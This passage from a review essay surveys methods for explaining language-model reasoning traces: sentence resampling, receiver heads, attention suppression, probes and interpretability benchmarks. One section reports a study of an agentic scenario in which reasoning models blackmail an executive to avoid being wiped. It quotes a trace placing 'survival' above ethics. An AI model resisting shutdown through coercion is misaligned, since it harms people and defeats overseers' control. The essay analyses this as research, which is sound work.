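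The turn is also easy to miss by reading. The chance of a right answer was still falling at sentence 12, though a reader might well call that sentence the turning point because it already contains both of the ideas that matter. In it, the model says it should make sure that 20 is correct, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. In a post accompanying *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar warn that judging importance by eye often misses the sentences with the largest effect.

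*Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests this more broadly. It measures how much each step changes the model's chance of reaching its original answer, and calls a step consequential only if the change exceeds a threshold with high confidence. Such steps were relatively rare. A language model asked to judge the text failed to identify them precisely. Models trained to identify them did reasonably well on incorrect traces but poorly on correct ones.

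### Plans and doubts

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common, at 33%, followed by recalled facts at 20%, plans at 16% and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, at 14%. Calculations ranked as the most important type with forced answering, but with resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. The same pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 based on Llama.

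The two rankings measure different things. Multiplying 6 by 65,536 changes what the model can answer immediately, but the model was almost certain to do it once its plan was to convert 66666 to decimal. The multiplication's low counterfactual importance therefore means that the model was going to do it anyway, not that the answer could be reached without it.

The choice of problems probably favours this result. When a model solves a problem about half the time, some of its choices affect the answer, and it makes many of those choices in its plans. On an easier problem, every plan the model is likely to generate might lead to the same answer.

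Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence on a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence like the later one appears when the earlier sentence is present and when the model has replaced it with something different:

$$\text{importance}(S_i\to S_j)=P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid S_i)-P(S_j\text{ appears}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)$$

They illustrate this with an incorrect trace for a problem about how many more 4s than 8s are needed to print the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model subtracted 98 from 187 to get 89, then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark raised the probability of each of five later sentences, most of them checks, by 0.25 to 0.32. But the checks didn't find the mistake, and the trace still ended with a wrong answer. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so the difference should have been 90.

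### Sentences that attract attention

Resampling treats the model as a black box. Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of the same sentences inside the network, starting with attention. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later.

Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers measured the difference with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme:

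$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\tfrac1n\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^4}{\big(\tfrac1n\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^2\big)^2}$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention that sentence $k$ receives and $\bar a$ is the average. The kurtosis is 8.1 if one of ten sentences gets all the attention, and 1 if five of the ten share it equally.

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest values "receiver heads". Largely the same heads had high values in both halves of the problem set (a correlation of 0.67), and they tended to attend to the same sentences. They attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations.

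For the hexadecimal trace, Bogdan and Macar list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as receiving high attention. Two of them begin a calculation. In the others, the model notices the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, decides to recheck its work, confirms the total, and returns to the conflict. These six sentences divide the trace into recognisable stages, but the list doesn't include sentence 13.

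Switching off receiver heads gives some evidence that the model depends on them. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. Switching off 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced accuracy to 28% when they were the top receiver heads and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the difference was smaller, at 49% and 53%. Losing over a quarter of its heads badly damages the model whichever heads are chosen, so the experiment provides little information about what receiver heads do in normal operation.

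A sentence's position also affects its score. Attention weights at each token sum to 1, so later sentences share that total with more sentences, but they are also closer to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of position invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only minimally.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Attention weights don't establish causes, so the third method intervenes on attention directly. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the text. They measured the KL divergence between each later token's predicted distributions with and without the block, then averaged the log of that divergence over the tokens in each later sentence.

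The strongest effects in the hexadecimal trace link sentences that are far apart:

| Blocked sentence | Later sentence affected |
|---|---|
| 12: the model should check the answer of 20 | 43: the conversion gives 19 |
| 12: the model should check the answer of 20 | 66: perhaps leading zeros don't count |
| 43: the conversion gives 19 | 65: why do the results differ? |
| 32: the decimal value is 419,430 | 46: the model decides to recheck its calculations |
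| 32: the decimal value is 419,430 | 59: the value seems correct |

Bogdan and colleagues read the first three rows as a tentative circuit for self-correction, in which the model doubts an answer, finds a conflicting one, asks why they differ and arrives at an explanation. The transcript doesn't follow this sequence as neatly. Two sentences after suggesting that leading zeros don't count, the model repeats that five digits make 20 bits. In sentence 71 it asks which answer is correct, and the rollouts don't all reach 19 until after sentence 73. The links show which sentences the later predictions relied on, but they don't show that sentence 66 resolved the conflict.

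Sentence 13 doesn't appear in the table either. Blocking attention to it after the reasoning is written leaves the whole conversion in the text, so the model can use that for later sentences instead. The method isolates "direct" effects only in the sense that the words in between stay the same. The activations at those words change, because attention from them to the sentence is also blocked.

### Weak agreement

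The three methods agree only loosely. The table gives the average Spearman correlations between their rankings, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and attention suppression | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
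| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Resampling and suppression correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues consider the size of the correlation substantial, since the methods measure partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. But at a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Receiver heads require much less compute than rollouts, but anyone who used them to choose which sentences to resample would miss many of the important ones.

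*ReasoningFlow* gives another reason for caution about suppression. Suppression scores were better than chance at predicting which earlier sentence a later one builds on, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. Blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training, and they did not examine error correction or cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the same result.

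### Ideas that come back

Error correction is a serious problem for resampling. If the model writes something else in place of sentence 13 but proposes the same conversion five sentences later, the answer will still be 19, and sentence 13 will look unimportant even though its idea was essential.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling repeatedly. Whenever a sentence with a similar meaning reappears, they resample again from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions it takes before the idea stays away. They then recalculate importance using only rollouts in which it never returns:

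$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Macar and colleagues used this method to test whether a model's stated reasons cause its actions. In a scenario designed by Lynch and colleagues (2025), a model plays an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 pm. Some models respond with blackmail, and their traces can include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

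Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was also very low, at 0.001 to 0.003. If the probability of blackmail had been 50%, that would correspond to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

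Plans score high partly because of how the measure works. If the model never plans to threaten the executive, it very likely won't threaten him. Selecting rollouts without such plans therefore almost guarantees a different outcome, while selecting rollouts without statements about survival does not.

The low score for self-preservation is therefore the more informative result, but it concerns the sentences in the model's reasoning, not its motives. The emails announcing the wipe are still in the prompt when the model's reasoning doesn't mention survival. Macar and colleagues describe the low score as a null finding and don't take it as definitive evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, since the activations might represent something the text doesn't.

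### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also compared inserted sentences with ones the model might have written itself, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the act, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and some came from other models or from the same model's other traces. To get sentences the model might have written itself, they sampled many next sentences from it at the same point in the trace and kept those with the intended meaning.

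Sentences inserted from elsewhere had almost no effect on the final action. The model's own alternatives had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing.

The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones, although the model ignored 25% of handwritten sentences and only 11% of resampled ones. Handwritten doubts often changed what the model wrote next, but the effect didn't last, which fits the suggestion that models overwrite text that doesn't belong.

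This matters for tests that insert errors or delete sentences, because a model that ignores a sentence it didn't write may still depend heavily on its own sentences. However, the comparison covers decisions about how to act, and a wrong number in an arithmetic problem may affect the model differently.

### Influence without a turning point

Some influences on a model's answer have no clear turning point like sentence 13. Macar and colleagues took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

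The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

Because every trace in the sample ended with the hinted answer, the share had to rise at some point, with or without a hint. Comparing these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show whether the gradual rise is specific to hints.

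Measuring small effects like these requires a different design. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and ran a single rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects on the decision. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified or mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, made rejection more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

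### What 14,400 rollouts cost

At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts. Each sentence needs only one new set because the rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from just before the next. On average, each rollout rewrites about half of the trace, or 2,100 tokens, so the model generates about 30 million tokens to explain one trace of 4,208 tokens. At the $2 per million tokens that Bigelow and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5, that would cost about $60. All 20 traces would take 288,000 rollouts.

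The real number is somewhat lower, because Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before the model had converged on an answer. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many rollouts. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying finished traces than to monitoring a model while it runs. They suggest concentrating the rollouts on the most promising positions, and *Forking Fast* proposes a way to estimate the same curves from fewer samples.

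### Predicting importance from activations

If activations already contain information about which sentences matter, a probe could replace most of the rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that lightweight probes can predict the kind of importance scores that resampling produces, using many orders of magnitude less compute. The paper presents this as a sign that the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artefacts of the measurement.

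A probe that predicts importance scores from activations doesn't necessarily show that the scores measure importance. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could often identify from activations whether a sentence was a plan, a calculation or an expression of doubt. Since importance varies by sentence type, a probe could predict part of the score from the type alone. It would predict an artefact just as well if that artefact also varied by type.

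Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) define importance differently in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They call a step important if the model can no longer reach the correct answer without it. Using mathematics problems, they cut each trace off at the point where it was enough to produce the answer, then removed as many steps as they could. The model still had to reach the correct answer from the remaining steps in at least four of five attempts, and those steps had to be reasonably likely text for the model to write.

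They compared three ways of ordering the removals in five models and two sets of problems. A smaller remainder is better:

| Order of removal | Steps left |
|---|---|
| Influence scores from gradients | 18–31% |
| Random | 22–33% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31–43% |

The gradient scores beat the random order in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by a small margin. Gemini's ranking did worse than the random order in all ten, which is further evidence that a step's importance is hard to judge from the text.

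Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes on each step's activations to predict whether the step was important or removable. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed the step without the text before it. A step's activations can't contain information about later text, so the information about its importance must be present before the model writes the steps that follow. A probe could also use one model's activations to predict the labels for another model's traces.

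The 80% figure leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers didn't label steps that they removed only in the final round of pruning, so the probe just had to separate clearly influential steps from clearly irrelevant ones.

A removable step can also be the one that changed the outcome. If sentence 13 is deleted from the hexadecimal trace but the conversion to 419,430 and the count of 19 bits remain, the model can still answer 19. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, yet it would probably count as removable by this definition. A probe trained on these labels finds the steps in the written trace that the answer depends on, which aren't necessarily the steps where the model could have reasoned differently.

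### Computation that never reaches the text

Resampling can only vary what the model writes. When a model answers "Shrewsbury" without mentioning Darwin, there is no sentence about Darwin to replace. If a model computes the answer before it begins to write and that answer never changes, every rollout from every point gives the same answer, so every sentence scores zero.

Resampling can miss a strong influence from the prompt for the same reason. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint to a cosine of 0.8, the hint came before all of the reasoning, so it would stay in place if the line with the cosine were resampled. If the model reliably works backwards from the hint, the new samples will keep giving 0.8, and the line will look unimportant.

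Resampling also doesn't explain why a step was likely. In the hexadecimal trace, it shows that proposing the conversion raised the chance of reaching 19, but not what made the model likely to propose it. The doubt in sentence 12 may have contributed, or the model may have represented the problem with the leading zero without writing it down. Bigelow and colleagues suggest patching activations at forking tokens, which could test such explanations.

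Patching at the end of sentence 12 could at most explain how likely the model was to convert the number. All 100 rollouts from that point start with the same text, and therefore the same activations, so random sampling determines which of them go on to convert it.

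## How can an explanation of a reasoning process be tested?

Results from resampling, attention suppression and receiver heads often differ on which sentences of a trace matter. Nobody knows the procedure a large language model follows, so researchers cannot directly check which method is right.

Testing an explanation properly requires knowing how the model does a task, not just how the task works. Arras and colleagues scored attribution methods on sentences such as "The officers that love the skater smile", where the verb must agree with "officers". If a model relied on some other word and still got the verb right, a method that faithfully identified that word would score badly.

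### Planting a procedure

One way to test an explanation is to apply it to a model built to follow a known procedure. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of its example programs sorts numbers. Given 3, 1, 2, the compiled network first counts how many numbers are smaller than each one (2, 0 and 1), then uses a second attention layer to move each number to the position given by its count. If an explanation had the network moving the numbers before counting, anyone could see from the program that it was wrong.

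However, compiled networks are unusually simple, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own direction. A method that works on them could still fail on a model with superposition.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known procedures. They assigned each step of a procedure to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they repeatedly replaced a component's activation with its activation on another input, and penalised the network if its output differed from what the procedure would give if the matching step's result were swapped in the same way.

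Even when a component correctly computes its assigned step, other components can interfere. Suppose the assigned component correctly computes $3x+2$. Two other components could add $x$ and subtract $x$, so that their effects cancel out. Swaps in the assigned component would not reveal the problem, but a swap in either of the others would change the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any such change. Likewise, an analyst testing an explanation also has to intervene on the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

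The main evaluation used 16 of the collection's 86 models to compare five methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Edge attribution patching, a gradient approximation, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, was a strong competitor to ACDC. Each model performs only one small task, so Gupta and colleagues say the models have too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

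### Small models that found their own procedure

Another approach is to train a small model on a task simple enough for researchers to work out what it learned. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters. Given the connections in a 16-node tree, a starting node (the root) and a goal node, the model produced the path from the root to the goal. Its path was correct for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

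The model writes the path from root to goal but finds it by working backward from the goal. The first layer stores each connection at one token and copies the goal to the current position. Each later layer can then look up the node above the last one found, so the model can climb five levels in one forward pass. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, and joins them in the last layers.

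To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input where, according to the explanation, it should mean the same thing. Their explanation predicts that the attention head in layer 4, for example, writes the node three levels above the goal. They took that head's output from a different tree with the same node in that place. The score compares the resulting loss (the model's prediction error) with that of the intact model and of random guessing:

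$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

Losses of 0.2 for the scrubbed model, 0.1 for the intact model and 3.0 for guessing, for example, would give a score of 97%. The actual scores were close to 100% for paths of up to five steps. Because the explanation specifies which node each layer adds, the test also checks the order of the steps.

The explanation has a known limit on longer paths, where the same swaps in the last two layers caused the model to make confident mistakes. In a separate experiment, replacing the stored partial paths had no effect on paths of up to four steps, little effect on five-step paths and a large effect on longer ones.

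Brinkmann's model does all its steps inside single forward passes. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied models that write down every step. In one task, a two-layer model reads a string of 0s and 1s, then writes a digit for each position: 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd, 0 if it is even. For 1, 1, 0, 1 it writes 1, 0, 0, 1. To write the third digit, the first layer finds where the input ended, which the model uses to work out which step it is on. The second layer fetches the third input digit, 0, and the feed-forward part combines this with the last digit written, also 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head.

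One test of the explanation was to remove attention links. Keeping only the links in the explanation left accuracy perfect, while removing the link to the end of the input or the link to the next item reduced it to nearly random. A second test started with a model trained to copy its input and retrained only the last feed-forward layer on the odd-or-even task. The model reached perfect accuracy in under 20 passes through the data, as one would expect if fetching and updating are separate.

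Models can write the same steps using different internal procedures. Some models with smaller activations attended only to every second input, apparently because the first layer had already combined neighbouring inputs. A one-layer model, which can't contain an iteration head, also learned to write the correct states.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Cabannes and colleagues expect large models to develop similar circuits for multi-step reasoning, while Brinkmann and colleagues say they don't know whether models trained on natural language solve the task in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses the parallel search in Brinkmann's model alongside reports of attention heads in large models that work on abstract variables, but this similarity doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same. The iteration head has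 a closer parallel in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, in which Kudo, Aoki and colleagues examined language models on controlled arithmetic problems and concluded that they work out the answer step by step as they write.

### Breadth first or depth first?

For a large model, researchers can at least compare rival procedures that lead to different predictions. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends using route-finding for this because its algorithms are well understood in computer science. Suppose room A opens onto B and C, B opens onto D, and C opens onto E. A breadth-first search visits all the nearest rooms before going further, so its order is A, B, C, D, E. A depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another, so its order is A, B, D, C, E. Both can find the same route to E, so the answer doesn't show which search a model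 used.

In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025), the same group looked for these orders inside Llama-3.1-8B. They used the model's activations, layer by layer, to extract the sequences of places it might be considering, and found support for neither search. Attention shifted in a cascade towards the correct path as the model processed the prompt, and the activations for the goal gradually separated from those for its competitor. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to rely on an accurate map or a step-by-step search.

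A model that uses neither of two algorithms may still use another. Brinkmann's model, for example, climbs from the goal towards the root, so a researcher who looked only for searches that spread out from the root would have missed its orderly procedure. The result also depends on whether the extraction method could have detected a search. Researchers could test this by running the method on a network with a planted breadth-first search.

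### Shared benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, set common tests for two kinds of explanation. The first kind is a circuit. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. If $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the original and altered prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is

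$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{empty})}$$

If the value is 3.8 for the circuit, 5 for the model and −1 for an empty circuit, $f$ is 0.8, which is 0.2 away from a perfect match. The benchmark averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, so a lower average is better.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was the best method overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22 on 11 combinations of model and task, where lower is better. Random circuits scored about 0.7. Information Flow Routes, which supplied the basic score for FlashTrace, ranged from 0.22 to 0.83 and did worse than random on three of the 11 combinations. Finding circuits is a different task from scoring input tokens, but the result supports the caution that proximity is not the same as causal effect.

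The methods rank differently on the one model in the benchmark that has a planted circuit. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the true connections, Information Flow Routes and the best overall method both scored 0.71. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random circuits, possibly because it takes so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single model, but preserving a model's behaviour is evidently different from finding its true circuit.

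The second kind of explanation claims that certain features of an activation hold a variable. For example, one hypothesis might be that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. To test this, the researcher replaces the features that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows how often Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers. "Neurons" here are the individual numbers in an activation.

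| What the researcher replaces | Position of the right option | Carried digit | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to fit the hypothesis | 74% | 54% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 38% | 64% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 35% | 53% |

SAE features did worse than neurons, which require no dictionary. Even replacing the whole activation did better than SAE features at the best layer, scoring 72% to their 67% on the position of the right option. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs also performed poorly against simple steering methods on another benchmark, AxBench.

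No method found clear evidence of a carried digit. The models may store the digit in a form these methods can't detect, or they may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do when adding 36 and 59.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later progress on the same benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions each improved the circuits. Methods that used nonlinear functions did substantially better on variables. Those gains need cautious interpretation because a flexible function may construct a variable that the model doesn't use, just as a flexible probe can learn the task itself.

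*SAEBench* (2025) offers a wider set of measures, but only for SAEs. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one of them is the accuracy of a classifier trained on only a few SAE features to recognise a concept such as a language or a profession. High accuracy means that a few features capture the concept. The measures in *SAEBench* are proxies, since nobody knows the model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that benchmarks on real models are too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. They instead generated artificial activations from known features. One type of SAE exploited the noise created by overlapping features to reconstruct these activations better without learning the true features.

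### A network that has learned nothing

A method should give different results for a trained network and one whose weights are still random, because the random network has nothing to explain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE features do badly on this test, since the usual automatic scores for how interpretable features are don't distinguish the two kinds of network.

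Even a random network receives different vectors for different words, and its layers mix those vectors without erasing them. An SAE could therefore find a feature that responds to "wait" in a network that has never learned to reconsider anything. The feature's label would accurately describe the text, but not a computation the network had learned. Ma and colleagues' failed search for reasoning features points to the same weakness.

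The check could easily extend to reasoning. A random network can't write a sensible trace, but it can process one that a trained model wrote. Researchers could then draw the same attention maps or label the same features in both networks. If the random network's map also had a clear path from doubt to correction, the path in the trained network would be poor evidence of self-correction. A difference between the maps would show only that the method responds to training, not that its explanation is right.

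### Many explanations that fit

More than one explanation may score perfectly on a causal test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this identifiability problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

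Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of the neurons in each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. All 159 scored 100% on the interchange test that MIB uses.

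As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest didn't narrow them down to one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise, so there is very little evidence to separate the candidate explanations. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models do far more tasks, which might reduce the number further. But researchers usually test an explanation of a language model on a narrow set of prompts, so evidence is again scarce. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but think that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why.

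Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably, even if it isn't the only one. This is less satisfying for a sequence of decisions, because two explanations that predict the same output can differ on what the model decided first.

### Getting the order wrong

Suppose a model working on the cookie problem writes "Four batches of two dozen make 96 cookies" without writing any intermediate steps. An analyst proposes that it multiplied 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, then 8 by 12. In fact, it multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 cookies per batch, then 24 by 4.

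A deletion test can't detect the mistake about order. Suppose the probability of "96" is 0.95 with the full question, 0.20 after the analyst masks "four", 0.10 after also masking "two", and 0.05 after also masking "dozen". The steep fall shows that all three words matter, which is true under either order. The scores that pass this test, whether on RISE or MAS, contain no information about order.

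Patching can separate the two accounts, provided that the analyst chooses inputs on which they disagree. The analyst finds the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate result and replaces it with one from another question:

| Source of the replacement | Prediction if the model has 8 dozen | Prediction if the model has 24 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Six batches of two dozen | 144 | 96 |
| Four batches of three dozen | 144 | 144 |

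If the model answers 96 after the first replacement and 144 after the second, the analyst's account is wrong. Without the second replacement, an answer of 96 could mean that the analyst had patched an activation the model doesn't use. A third patch, from "four batches of 36 cookies", would help check that the activation holds a number of cookies rather than the "two" in "two dozen".

The same reasoning applies to order in a written trace. Suppose the proposed explanation is that a doubt led the model to change its method. If so, removing the doubt and letting the model write on should make the change less likely. Changing the method should have no effect on whether the doubt appears, since later text can't affect earlier text. The written order is therefore easy to establish, but it doesn't show the internal order, because the model may have settled on the new method before it expressed the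 doubt. To test this, the analyst has to intervene on the activations at both moments.

Testing a claim about when a model chooses a method requires interventions both before and after the supposed decision. If the model chooses multiplication at a particular token, swapping the relevant activation just before that token should change the method. Swapping the same activation after the decision should have little effect, unless the computation at later tokens still uses it. An explanation that gives a time but predicts no difference between these two interventions does not identify when the decision happened.

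### Predicting a fresh trace

The strongest evidence comes from predicting what a model will write after a specific intervention. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) did this with Phi-4 on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They grouped activations from the model's reasoning traces into 50 clusters and used the surrounding text to label them. One cluster seemed to represent going to the nearest city next, and others represented proposing a route or computing a distance. They then built vectors for several clusters and added each one to the activations while the model generated new responses.

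Lippl and colleagues compared six vectors on six behaviours, and each behaviour responded most to a vector with a relevant role. The nearest-city vector increased the share of routes that followed the nearest-city rule, while the route-proposing vector increased the number of routes. Adding the distance vector partway through a response made the model compute a distance sooner, and subtracting it made this less likely. These results are better evidence than the labels alone, because each label led to a prediction that could have failed. They show that the vectors can produce these behaviours, but not that the model normally uses them in the same way.

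They also measured how often one cluster followed another. The model tended to stay within a group of related clusters before moving to another group, and it cycled through the groups repeatedly. These frequencies show the usual order of steps, but not whether one step causes the next.

A fair test of prediction also needs a mix of cases where the explanation expects the answer to change and cases where it expects no change. When Han and colleagues swapped candidate names, an analyst could have been right nearly every time by always predicting that the final answer would stay the same, without understanding the model's reasoning. MIB balances its questions about cities so that half of the interventions should change the answer and half should not.

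An explanation has to hold on traces that the analyst didn't use to find it. If a sentence appears to raise the chance of the right answer by 30 percentage points in 100 rollouts, a second set of 100 should show roughly the same effect. A similar result confirms the measurement only for that trace. A claim about how the model solves a type of problem has to be tested on new traces and new problems. If the model solves that type of problem in several ways, the explanation should predict how often it uses each one.

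### What has reached long traces

Researchers already intervene on long reasoning traces and let the model continue. Lippl and colleagues steer the model, while Bogdan's and Macar's groups resample sentences. They often repeat their measurements over many rollouts or traces. But most of these experiments measure an effect without testing a prediction made beforehand.

The tests with an answer key don't yet cover long reasoning in which a model switches approaches. The models in *Tracr* and *InterpBench* run short programs, and MIB covers brief answers. MIB's tests for variables also leave out examples that the model gets wrong, which excludes most of what an analyst would want to know about failed reasoning. Méloux and colleagues could count every explanation only because their networks were tiny. The models with iteration heads do write out their reasoning, but for at most 32 steps, and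 they never switch approaches.

The order of reasoning steps is the least tested part of an explanation. Brinkmann and colleagues checked it across the layers of a small model, while Lippl and colleagues described it across the steps of long traces without testing whether one step led to the next. A useful intermediate case would be a small model trained to write out a search with dead ends, following a known rule for when to turn back. Researchers could use probes, attribution graphs and resampling to try to identify where the model abandoned a route, then check each method's answer against the rule.
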